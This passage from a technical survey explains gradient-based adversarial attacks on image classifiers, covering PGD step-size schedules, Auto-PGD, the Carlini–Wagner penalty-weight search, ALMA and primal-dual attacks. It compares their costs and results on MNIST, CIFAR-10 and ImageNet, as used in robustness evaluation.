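A zero gradient has no direction, and normalising it would mean dividing by zero. *SDM* (2026) avoids this by adding a small constant to the gradient's length, so the attack stays where it is when the gradient is zero. Normalising also changes how steps behave near a smooth maximum. Ordinary gradient steps get shorter there because the gradient shrinks, but normalised steps stay the same length until the attack shortens them.

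### Three ways to keep pixels valid

Clipping is easy to combine with plain gradient steps but harder with an optimiser whose updates depend on earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to keep pixel values between 0 and 1 while minimising the perturbation's length plus a weighted loss.

With projection, the attack clips the image after each step but leaves the optimiser's stored momentum unchanged. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the next one, so it can keep a pixel at its bound after the gradient has changed direction. Suppose a pixel has reached 1.0 with a stored momentum of +0.05 per step, and the gradient now contributes −0.01 per step. If the momentum decays by a factor of 0.9 each time, its next values are 0.035, 0.022, 0.009 and −0.002, so the pixel stays at 1.0 for three steps before it starts to decrease.

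The second method puts the clipping inside the objective, so the optimiser can store any value and the network receives the clipped version. The stored values and the momentum now agree, but the loss is flat with respect to any pixel that is being clipped. If the stored value is 1.2, the network receives 1.0, and it would still receive 1.0 if the stored value fell to 1.1. The derivative of the loss for that pixel is therefore zero, even if a lower value would help. In the formula as printed, only the loss term uses the clipped image, so the length term could still pull the pixel back, though without any information from the network.

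The third method is the change of variables from the tests of objectives, $x'_i = (\tanh w_i + 1)/2$. Every value of $w_i$ gives a valid pixel, so the optimiser needs no clipping and its momentum remains consistent. The derivative is

$$\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1-\tanh^2 w_i}{2} = 2x'_i(1-x'_i)$$

The derivative of $x'_i$ with respect to $w_i$ is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 at $x'_i = 0.99$. The gradient near the limit is therefore small instead of zero, so the pixel can still move back, but its gradient is about 25 times smaller than at mid-grey. An exactly black pixel would need $w_i = -\infty$, and Carlini and Wagner change the scaling slightly to avoid this.

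Their measurements for the best objective, the difference of logits, are below. The figures are mean l2 distances on MNIST, and every attack succeeded.

| Target class | Change of variables | Clipping inside the objective | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Random | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Hardest | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

Clipping inside the objective gave perturbations 12% to 24% longer than the change of variables did. Projection worked about as well as the change of variables, and slightly better for the harder targets. The optimiser was Adam, whose momentum can in principle cause problems with projection, but it did little harm here, perhaps because each run had 10,000 steps to recover.

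The choice mattered more with a poor objective. With a difference of probabilities as the objective and random targets, the success rate was 44% with the change of variables, 63% with clipping inside the objective and 74% with projection. But the mean distance of the successful attacks rose from 3.22 with the change of variables to 8.99 with clipping and 15.06 with projection, so many of the extra successes were far from the original image.

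Carlini and Wagner chose the change of variables for their final attack, but later l2 attacks mostly returned to clipping. Rony and colleagues clip after every step, and *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also enforces the pixel limits with a simple projection. Clipping suits a fixed radius better, because steps of the same length in $w$ can change the pixels by different amounts, depending on how close the pixels are to 0 or 1.

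Each value in a valid image file must also be a whole multiple of 1/255. A perturbation of length 0.148, the mean that Rony and colleagues found on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, would change each value by only about two-thirds of that step if spread evenly. Rounding at the end can therefore undo an attack. Carlini and Wagner round the finished image and, where that weakens the attack, adjust one pixel value at a time until it works again. Rony and colleagues round at every iteration, so the search takes the rounding into account.

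### Why a constant step size stalls

Suppose an attack moves along a line with a constant step of 0.2, and the loss peaks 0.33 from the start. Its positions are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, so it never gets closer than 0.07 to the peak. A step of 0.01 would reach the peak, but only after 33 steps. If the attack halves its step after each reversal, it moves to 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.325, and is within 0.005 of the peak after five steps.

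The problem is worse for l∞ attacks, where every pixel moves by the full step size however small its gradient entry is, so a pixel near its best value keeps jumping back and forth across it. If an attack has no randomness or momentum and returns to exactly the same point with the same step size, it will repeat the same path forever. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the behaviour of a fixed step to end l∞ runs early without weakening them. This can avoid a lot of computation, since strong attacks may need thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately.

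A common setting is 20 iterations with a step size of $0.25\varepsilon$. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses it in an l∞ test and describes it as consistent with common evaluation protocols. The steps add up to $5\varepsilon$, enough for the attack to cross the ball and come back, but the step size does not shrink as the attack proceeds.

Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on four networks trained to resist l∞ attacks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, using seven step sizes from $2\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon/100$. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except at very small step sizes, which did not give better final results. Since hundreds of additional iterations improved the results very little, the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

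### Cosine annealing

The simplest remedy is to shrink the step according to a formula fixed in advance. Cosine annealing lowers it slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. For step $k$ of a run with $K$ steps, the size is

$$\alpha_k = \alpha_{\text{end}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\alpha_{\text{start}}-\alpha_{\text{end}})\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\Big)$$

Rony and colleagues reduce the step size from 1 to 0.01. In a run of 100 steps, it is about 0.86 at step 25, 0.51 at step 50, 0.16 at step 75 and 0.03 at step 90.

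The first step has length 1, much longer than perturbations of about 0.15, but the attack rescales the perturbation to its current radius after every step. If $\delta$ has length 0.15, adding a step of length 1 along the gradient gives a vector within 9 degrees of the gradient, whatever direction $\delta$ had. Early steps therefore replace the direction almost completely. By the end, a step of length 0.01 can turn a perturbation of length 0.15 by only about 4 degrees, so late steps refine the direction.

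The schedule depends on the planned number of steps and does not adapt to the attack's progress. A 100-step run stopped after 50 steps still has a step size of about 0.5, so its result is likely to be worse than that of a run planned for 50 steps.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to shorten its steps only when progress slows. The user chooses the number of iterations and nothing else. Write $P$ for the projection that returns a point to the ball and the valid pixel range, $x_k$ for the current image and $\eta$ for the step size. Each iteration computes

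$$z = P\big(x_k + \eta\,\hat g\big), \qquad x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

The point $z$ is where an ordinary PGD step would land. The attack moves three-quarters of the way to $z$ and adds a quarter of its previous movement. Suppose one coordinate has just gone from 0.20 to 0.30 and the new gradient step would take it back to 0.10. The update gives $0.30 - 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.175$, so the coordinate moves back less than it would under an ordinary step. The first iteration has no previous movement, so it is an ordinary PGD step.

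This form of momentum also avoids the stuck pixels described above, because it uses the distance the image actually moved after projection. A pixel that clipping held at 1.0 did not move, so it carries no momentum into the next step.

The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, the full diameter of the ball, so that the attack can explore widely. At certain checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve it. The checkpoints are fractions $p_j$ of the total number of iterations, rounded up to whole steps, with

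$$p_0 = 0, \qquad p_1 = 0.22, \qquad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06)$$

The gaps start at 22% of the run and shrink to 6%, so the attack spends a long time exploring before it starts to refine. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

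The first condition detects most oscillation, and the second detects cycles that the first would miss. Suppose the loss repeatedly goes 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and back to 1.0. Three steps in four raise it, enough to pass the first condition, but the best value never exceeds 1.3. The second condition applies only if the step size has stayed the same, so a newly halved step gets at least one full interval before the lack of a new best value can trigger another halving.

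For 100 steps at radius 0.5, the rules give the following schedule. The last column shows the fastest possible decline, in which the attack halves the step size at every checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rises needed to pass the first test | Step size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1.0 |
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 0.5 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 0.25 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 0.125 |
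| 70 | 13 | 10 | 0.063 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.031 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.016 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.008 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.004 |

Whenever the attack halves its step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps cover a smaller area, so it makes sense to search around that point rather than the most recent one.

"Best" here means highest loss, and the image with the highest cross-entropy loss isn't always misclassified, as the earlier examples showed. An implementation should therefore save any misclassified image it finds. According to Cinà and colleagues, many attack implementations return only the last point, which may not be the best.

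In the same l∞ experiment, Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with budgets of 25 to 1,000 iterations. It reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum at every budget, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. With a larger budget, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, as expected from a longer period of exploration.

### What a run, a restart and a set of targets cost

Auto-PGD needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration, the same as plain PGD. Its step-size schedule uses only the loss at each point, which the forward pass already computes. When the attack returns to its best point, it can reuse the gradient it stored for that point. A 100-step run therefore takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes, plus one forward pass to check the final image.

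One run can end in a poor local maximum, so evaluators often restart the attack from the original image plus random noise. Carlini and Wagner draw starting points from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. Evaluators can also aim separate runs at different wrong classes. Each restart or targeted run takes as many passes as the first.

| Set of runs | Steps in total | Passes per image |
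|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 steps | 100 | 200 |
| Five runs from different starting points | 500 | 1,000 |
| Nine targeted runs | 900 | 1,800 |
| Five starting points and nine targeted runs | 1,400 | 2,800 |

These are upper limits for a fixed-radius attack, which can drop an image as soon as one run finds an adversarial example within the radius. A minimum-norm attack has to complete every run, because a later one may find a closer example.

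Scionis and colleagues allow each run 500 steps, or 1,000 passes, so one ordinary run, five restarts and nine targeted runs of a single attack would take 15,000 passes per image. They instead selected the combination of l2 runs that gave the best results within a limited number of passes. With 4,000 passes, they used 1,700 for restarts and none for targeted runs. With 12,000, they used 4,000 for restarts and 4,700 for targeted runs. Targeted runs seem to be worthwhile only after the options that need fewer passes have run out, at least for the attacks in their pool.

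When the number of passes is fixed, repeated runs leave fewer passes for other uses. Cinà and colleagues found two versions of Auto-PGD for the l1 norm, one with a single starting point and one with five. With a limit of 2,000 passes per image, their optimality scores were 90.9% and 26%, respectively. The benchmark uses a fixed-radius attack to search for the smallest radius by running it at up to ten radii. At 100 steps per run, five starting points need up to 1,000 passes for each radius, so the limit would cover two radii instead of ten. The difference in scores reflects how the passes were divided more than the value of restarts.

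### How much the schedule matters

Croce and Hein ran fixed-step PGD and Auto-PGD on their six networks trained for l2 robustness, giving every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. The fixed steps were $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$, each with and without momentum. For each network and loss, the robust accuracies under the seven attacks differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Auto-PGD was always within 0.05 points of the best fixed-step version, and sometimes slightly behind it.

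The geometry of the l2 ball probably explains much of this. Once the perturbation has reached the surface of the ball, each iteration adds a step of length $\alpha$ along the gradient and scales the result back to length $\varepsilon$. If the gradient's direction stays roughly constant, each iteration shrinks the part of the perturbation perpendicular to it by a factor of about $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\alpha)$. That factor is 0.91 for a step of $\varepsilon/10$, 0.8 for $\varepsilon/4$ and 0.33 for $2\varepsilon$. After 100 iterations, even the smallest of these steps leaves less than a ten-thousandth of the perpendicular part. An attack with a fixed step size can therefore converge on the surface of the ball, although it would oscillate around a peak inside it.

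The step size matters far more where the gradient changes direction quickly. On one CIFAR-10 network, an l∞ attack with the DLR loss gave a robust accuracy of 61.40% with a step of $\varepsilon/10$, 53.79% with $\varepsilon/4$ and 38.23% with $2\varepsilon$. Auto-PGD gave a little over 40%, which makes it much stronger than the attacks with the two smaller steps but weaker than the one with the largest. Croce and Hein think that defences like this one distort the loss so badly that a very large step, which amounts to a guided random search, works better than careful gradient ascent. Across their 43 l∞ networks, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six fixed-step versions on 32 with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Its main advantage is that users don't have to guess the right step size for a new network.

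The evidence from AttackBench is broader but less direct. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top attacks in the benchmark normalise the gradient or apply a linear projection to it, and that none in first place uses a fixed step size. They take this as confirmation that shrinking the steps leads to better solutions. However, this is a correlation, and the attacks also differ in their losses, how they adjust the radius and the quality of their code. Fixed-step attacks still reached the top five in some categories, including l2 on ImageNet. In that category, two implementations of Auto-PGD scored 95.9% and 36.2%. Both use the same kind of schedule, but one maximises the DLR loss and the other cross-entropy, which suggests that the choice of loss can matter more than the schedule.

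## Searching for the penalty weight: the Carlini–Wagner attack and later methods

A minimum-norm attack has to change the label while keeping the perturbation short, and these aims conflict. The penalty method combines them in one objective, the perturbation's length plus a loss that applies until the image is misclassified, and minimises it with an ordinary optimiser. The penalty weight $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. If $c$ is too small, the attack never reaches the decision boundary, and if it is too large, the attack tends to cross the boundary farther from the original image than necessary. The right value differs from image to image, so these attacks use most of their computation to search for it.

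### From L-BFGS to Carlini and Wagner

Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported adversarial examples in image classifiers, found them by minimising

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + \mathrm{CE}_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_t$ is the cross-entropy for the target class $t$. They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from past gradients and, in the version they chose, keeps every pixel within its limits. One minimisation deals with one value of $c$. To find a good value, they put a line search around it: try a weight, look at the result, adjust the weight and start again. In their formula $c$ multiplies the length, so raising it shortens the perturbation. From here on, $c$ multiplies the loss, as it did in the tests of objectives, and raising it makes success more likely.

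Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty and the search and replaced most of the rest. Their l2 attack minimises

$$\big\|x'(w) - x\big\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} f_i(x'(w)) - f_t(x'(w)),\; -\kappa\Big), \qquad x'(w) = \tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$$

The loss is the best of Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives, the $\tanh$ keeps the pixels valid, and $\kappa$ is set to zero to find the shortest perturbation. The optimiser is Adam, which scales each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum gave solutions of the same quality, but Adam converged much faster. The earlier attack's optimiser, L-BFGS, was not its main problem. On networks trained with defensive distillation, L-BFGS failed with cross-entropy but worked with Carlini and Wagner's objective.

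The paper describes the search over $c$ only as a modified binary search. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, implements it like this:

1. Set $c$ to 0.001, with 0 as its lower bound and $10^{10}$ as its upper bound.
2. Start from the original image with a fresh Adam state, and run 10,000 iterations with a learning rate of 0.01.
3. At every iteration, check whether the current image has the required label and is closer than the best one so far. If so, save it.
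4. If any iteration of this round succeeded, $c$ becomes the upper bound. If none did, it becomes the lower bound.
5. If a round has already succeeded, take the midpoint of the two bounds as the next $c$. If not, multiply $c$ by 10.
6. After nine rounds, return the closest successful image from any of them.

A round counts as successful even if the attack strayed back across the boundary before the end, because the check runs at every iteration.

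### Five rounds on an invented image

Suppose the true class leads by 5 logits, and the lead shrinks by 5 for each unit of distance the attack moves, so the boundary is 1.0 away. At distance $s$, the squared length increases at a rate of $2s$, and the loss, weighted by $c$, decreases at a rate of $5c$. The two rates balance at $s = 2.5c$, so the attack reaches the boundary only if $c$ is at least 0.4.

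The search below starts from a weight of 0.01, the value Rony and colleagues used. The distances for the two successful rounds are made up, on the assumption that a larger weight gives a slightly larger distance.

| Round | $c$ | Result | Best distance so far | Range left for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | Stalls at 0.025 | none | above 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Stalls at 0.25 | none | above 0.1 |
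| 3 | 1 | Succeeds at 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.55 | Succeeds at 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.1 to 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.325 | Stalls at 0.81 | 1.04 | 0.325 to 0.55 |

The sixth round would use 0.4375. After nine rounds, the range would have narrowed to 0.395 to 0.409, and five of the rounds would have produced no adversarial example. Starting from Carlini's default of 0.001 would add another failed round at the beginning.

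Each round also starts again from the original image. It uses the bound on $c$ from the previous round but not any adversarial example found there. Carlini and Wagner did reuse earlier solutions in their attacks for other norms, and they report that this greatly reduced the number of iterations needed in each round.

### Why the smallest successful weight

In theory, every $c$ above 0.4 would give the same answer for this image. At $c = 0.4$, the combined objective is lowest on the boundary, where the loss is zero. Raising $c$ doesn't change the objective there and increases it wherever the loss is positive, so the minimum stays in the same place.

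Large weights give worse results because of the optimiser. When $c$ is large, the first iterations follow the loss gradient almost alone and may cross the boundary at a distant point, and the length term cannot always move the image from there to the nearest boundary point. Carlini and Wagner tested weights from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded with weights below 0.1, while with weights above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations.

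Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest $c$ that works. The perturbation it gave was within 5% of the best 70% of the time and within 30% of the best 98% of the time. "Best" here means the result of the same attack with the best choice of $c$, so these figures don't measure the distance to the true minimum. The attack also keeps the closest image from all rounds, so if a larger $c$ happened to give a shorter perturbation, it returns that one.

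### Why one weight doesn't suit every image

The balance in the example holds more generally. At the closest point on a smooth decision boundary, ignoring the pixel limits, the pull of the squared length must equal the pull of the loss. With $d^*$ for the smallest distance and $\|\nabla m\|$ for the length of the margin's gradient at that point, this gives

$$c^* = \frac{2d^*}{\|\nabla m\|}$$

The required penalty weight is the Lagrange multiplier of the misclassification constraint. It is larger when the image is far from the decision boundary or when the network's margin changes slowly with the input. Adversarial training tends to produce both conditions. Multiplying a network's logits by 100 divides the required weight by 100.

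Rony and colleagues recorded the best $c$ that the nine-round attack found for each MNIST image. The values ranged from about 0.0005 ($2^{-11}$) to 32 ($2^5$), a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained networks often needed the higher values.

Covering a range this wide uses up rounds. For an image that needs a weight of 32, a search starting from 0.01 fails at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 before it succeeds at 100, which leaves four of its nine rounds to narrow the interval between 10 and 100. A nine-round search starting from 0.001 also can't reach any weight above $10^5$.

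### What the search costs

Nine rounds of 10,000 iterations require up to 90,000 gradients per image, or 180,000 forward and backward passes. Running a targeted attack on each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 would require up to 1.62 million passes per image.

Early stopping reduces this. In Carlini's code, it is an option that is off by default. Every 1,000 iterations, it compares the objective with its value at the previous check and ends the round unless the objective has fallen by at least 0.01%. Rony and colleagues ran the attack with early stopping, untargeted, on 1,000 images from each dataset:

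| Dataset | Gradients per image | Passes per image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007 | 108,014 | 14 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 72,018 | 30 minutes |
| ImageNet | 21,309 | 42,618 | 35.5 hours |

ImageNet needed the fewest passes but took by far the most time, because each pass runs the much larger Inception v3 network. It took about two minutes per image on one graphics card, even with 50 images running at once.

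These averages depend on how the images are grouped. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 images ran in single batches of 1,000, and the check in Carlini's code uses the objective summed over the batch. If the version that Rony and colleagues used does the same, no image stops until the batch as a whole stops improving. The CIFAR-10 figure fits this, since 36,009 is the total for nine rounds if each ends one iteration after a check.

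The savings are also much smaller in other tests. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* reports the full 180,000 passes on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and about 143,000 and 148,000 on two defended ones.

The attack may not need 10,000 iterations per round. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time, and used 10,000 "for completeness". In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, the extra iterations made little difference on CIFAR-10. The median distances on the three networks were 0.10, 0.70 and 0.96 with 1,000 iterations per round, and 0.10, 0.70 and 0.95 with 10,000. But on an MNIST network trained with TRADES, a defence against l∞ attacks, the longer rounds cut the median from 3.32 to 2.28. Because nobody knows in advance which kind of network they are testing, there is reason to run the longer version at least once.

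Carlini and Wagner chose not to publish running times because the comparison would have been unfair. They had made their l2 attack 10 to 100 times faster by processing hundreds of images in parallel, but hadn't optimised the other attacks in this way. They say only that no attack took more than a few minutes per image and that theirs were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier l2 attacks.

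### Cutting the attack to 100 iterations

Rony and colleagues also limited the attack to 100 iterations, or at most 200 passes, run either with a fixed $c$ (1×100) or in four rounds of 25 (4×25). The distances below are means for untargeted attacks. The success rates are for each image's hardest target class, and the ImageNet figure for the full targeted attack comes from Carlini and Wagner's paper.

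| Dataset | Measure | 9×10,000 | 1×100 | 4×25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mean distance | 1.396 | 1.592 | 1.738 |
| MNIST | Success, hardest target | 100% | 31.7% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean distance | 0.154 | 0.173 | 0.192 |
| CIFAR-10 | Success, hardest target | 100% | 95.8% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet | Mean distance | 0.469 | 0.986 | 1.581 |
| ImageNet | Success, hardest target | 100% | 66.2% | 80.6% |

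On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the short attacks gave perturbations 12% to 25% longer. On ImageNet, the perturbations were 2.1 and 3.4 times as long. A single run gave shorter perturbations than four rounds, because each round restarted from the original image and had only 25 iterations, too few to refine the perturbation. But four rounds succeeded more often on hard targets, because the attack could raise $c$ after a failed round.

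For the short versions, Rony and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and $c$ for each dataset and kept the best, and the 200 passes don't include that tuning. But they chose the settings that worked best for targeted attacks, so the untargeted distances may be a little larger than necessary.

The learning rates they chose for MNIST suggest one reason why the standard attack needs so many iterations. Adam changes each variable by at most roughly the learning rate per iteration. In Carlini's code, a black pixel starts at about $w = -7.6$ and has to reach about $-1.5$ for a brightness of 0.05. This takes around 600 iterations at the standard learning rate of 0.01, about 60 at 0.1 and 12 at 0.5. The best rates on MNIST, whose images are mostly black, were 0.1 for the run of 100 iterations and 0.5 for the rounds of 25. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where few pixels are fully black, the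 best rate was still 0.01.

### One name, different attacks

The default settings of the "Carlini–Wagner" attack differ widely between software libraries. Foolbox uses Carlini's settings, but with early stopping on. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* (2019) uses five rounds of 1,000 iterations. Torchattacks runs 50 iterations with $c$ fixed at 1, because the binary search would take too long, according to its documentation.

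| Implementation | Rounds × iterations | First $c$ | Most passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 9 × 10,000 | 0.001 | 180,000 |
| Foolbox | 9 × 10,000 | 0.001 | 180,000 |
| Huawei | 5 × 1,000 | 0.01 | at least 55,000 with ten classes |
| Torchattacks | 1 × 50 | 1 (fixed) | 100 |

Huawei's version computes a separate gradient for every class at each iteration, then uses only two of them. With one gradient per iteration, it would need only 10,000 passes. By default, it also returns as soon as every image in the batch has an adversarial example, so it does little to shorten the perturbations. A user can switch off this early return, but the flag that records a success never resets between rounds. Once an image has succeeded, the search counts every later round as a success and keeps lowering $c$, even after it has become too small.

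With the settings in Torchattacks, any image that needs a weight above 1 will probably survive the attack, so a defence that pushes images into that range will look stronger than it is. The code also omits the slight rescaling that keeps $w$ finite for pixels of exactly 0 or 1, so their gradient is zero and the attack can never change them. On MNIST, these pixels make up most of the image.

Implementations also differ in early stopping. Carlini's option ends a round when progress stalls, while Foolbox's, according to its documentation, ends the inner search once it has found an adversarial example. Reports of Carlini–Wagner results therefore need to give the number of rounds and iterations, the starting weight, the learning rate and the stopping rule.

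### ALMA: adjusting the weight at every step

The binary search uses each round only to determine whether $c$ was large enough, even though every iteration shows whether the current image is misclassified and by how much. Some later attacks use this per-iteration information to adjust the weight during a single run.

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* adapts the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique from constrained optimisation. The method replaces the fixed term $c \cdot g$ with a curved penalty function $P(h, \rho, \mu)$, where $h$ measures how far the condition is from being met, $\mu$ estimates the Lagrange multiplier, and $\rho$ sets how sharply the penalty rises. The textbook version alternates between approximately minimising the objective and updating $\mu$. This proved too slow for attacks with only a few hundred steps, so the paper's attack, ALMA, updates both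 the perturbation and $\mu$ at every step.

For $h$, ALMA uses the difference-of-logits ratio with its sign reversed, so $h$ is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. Rescaling the logits therefore doesn't change the weight that ALMA needs. Its penalty function is

$$P(h,\rho,\mu) = \begin{cases} \mu h + \mu\rho h^2 + \tfrac16 \rho^2 h^3 & \text{if } h \ge 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu h}{1-\rho h} & \text{if } h < 0 \end{cases}$$

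The new multiplier is the slope of this function at the current $h$, smoothed by a moving average:

$$\hat\mu = \begin{cases} \mu_k + 2\mu_k\rho h + \tfrac12\rho^2h^2 & \text{if } h \ge 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu_k}{(1-\rho h)^2} & \text{if } h < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \mu_{k+1} = \beta\mu_k + (1-\beta)\hat\mu$$

At $h = 0$ the slope is $\mu_k$, so the weight doesn't change when the image is on the boundary. The weight rises while the classifier labels the image correctly and falls once the classifier mislabels it.

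For the earlier logits (10, 0, −2), with the first class as the true one, $h = 10/12 = 0.83$. Both $\mu$ and $\rho$ start at 1, so the slope is $1 + 1.67 + 0.35 = 3.01$. With $\beta = 0.9$, the weight $\mu$ rises from 1 to 1.20. If a later step reaches $h = -0.2$ with the weight still at 1.20, the slope is $1.20/1.44 = 0.83$ and the weight falls to 1.16.

Without smoothing, the updates produce spikes in $\mu$, and each spike lengthens the perturbation. On one MNIST image, ALMA found a perturbation of length 2.13 without smoothing and 1.71 with it. The paper uses $\beta = 0.9$ for 1,000 steps and 0.5 for 100, because heavy smoothing makes $\mu$ adapt too slowly for a short run.

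Under a second rule, the attack increases $\rho$ by 20% every 10 steps if it hasn't yet found an adversarial example and $h$ hasn't fallen by at least 5% since the last check. The step size stays constant until the first success and then decays to a hundredth of its starting value. For the l2 norm, the attack chooses the starting step size so that the first step moves the image by 0.1.

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Updating the weight adds no passes, because the attack computes the new $\mu$ before the backward pass, using the logits from the forward pass, which determine $h$. The table gives median l2 distances from the paper's tests. In the first column, the full attack took about 143,000 to 180,000 passes.

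| Network | Carlini–Wagner, 9×10,000 | ALMA, 200 passes | ALMA, 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| MNIST, trained against l2 attacks | 2.69 | 2.68 | 2.59 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 2.28 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | 2.6% success | 4.96 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l∞ attacks | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l2 attacks | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

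With 2,000 passes, ALMA found an adversarial example for every image and had the lower median on every network. On most networks the median was only 2% to 10% lower, so the main gain was that ALMA needed less computation. The exceptions are the two MNIST networks trained to resist l∞ attacks. On the CROWN-IBP network, the Carlini–Wagner attack broke 2.61% of images with 1,000 iterations per round and 2.63% with 10,000, so a lack of iterations doesn't explain the failure. The network's margin may be so flat that the search never reached a large enough $c$. DDN rescales every gradient to length 1 and broke 99% of images on the same network in 1,000 steps, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

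ALMA can be unreliable at small budgets. On CROWN-IBP, the median perturbation norm was almost four times as large with 200 passes as with 2,000, and the paper advises against runs of fewer than 100 steps. ALMA's results don't depend on tuning for each network, because only the smoothing, which varied with the budget, and the first step, which varied with the norm, were changed between runs.

### Primal-dual gradient descent

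Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the choice of perturbation and weight as a game between two players. One player changes the perturbation to minimise

$$\lambda_1\|\delta\|_2 + \lambda_2 \log\big(1+e^{m(x+\delta)}\big)$$

and the other changes the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ plays the part of $c$. The loss is a smooth function of the logit margin. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's, it never becomes flat, so it goes on pushing after the image has crossed the boundary, and a falling weight has to bring the image back.

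The second player uses only the predicted label. It raises $\lambda_2$ if the classifier is still right and lowers it if the classifier is wrong. The printed formula for the second player reverses this rule, rewarding a higher weight when the image is already misclassified, but the surrounding text describes it correctly. ALMA changes its weight more when the image is further from the boundary.

The attack updates the weights in the logarithm, which amounts to multiplying them, so they stay positive:

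$$\lambda_2 \leftarrow \lambda_2\, e^{\theta\nu}, \qquad \text{then rescale so that } \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1$$

Here $\theta$ is the learning rate, initially 0.1, and $\nu$ is the second player's gradient. If, for example, $\nu$ is 1 after a failure and −1 after a success, each failure raises the ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ by about 10.5%, and raising it a thousandfold takes about 70 failures in a row. That is about a seventh of a 500-step run, but far fewer steps than a round of the binary search. Matyasko and Chau also smooth the weight with a moving average.

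The basic method, PDGD, updates the perturbation with Adam and clips the pixels after each step. A variant, PDPGD, uses only the gradient of the loss and then applies the length penalty directly. For the l2 norm, this shortens the perturbation by a set amount without changing its direction, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that amount. The variant is most useful for norms such as l1 and l0, where gradients of the length work badly or don't exist.

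Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so a run of 500 steps takes 1,000 passes. Matyasko and Chau restart from random points and then refine the best result for another 500 steps, which takes about 11,000 passes with 10 restarts and 101,000 with 100. Their mean l2 distances are below. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack used its full 180,000 passes. On Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it used 18,000, and the primal-dual attack used about 2,000 with one restart or 11,000 with ten.

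| Network | Carlini–Wagner | Primal-dual, fewer restarts | Primal-dual, more restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, trained against l∞ attacks | 2.08 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, trained against l2 attacks | 2.34 | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.213 | 0.204 | 0.202 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l∞ attacks | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.695 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l2 attacks | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.682 |
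| Restricted ImageNet, undefended | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Restricted ImageNet, trained against l∞ attacks | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.10 |
| Restricted ImageNet, trained against l2 attacks | 3.65 | 3.56 | 3.54 |

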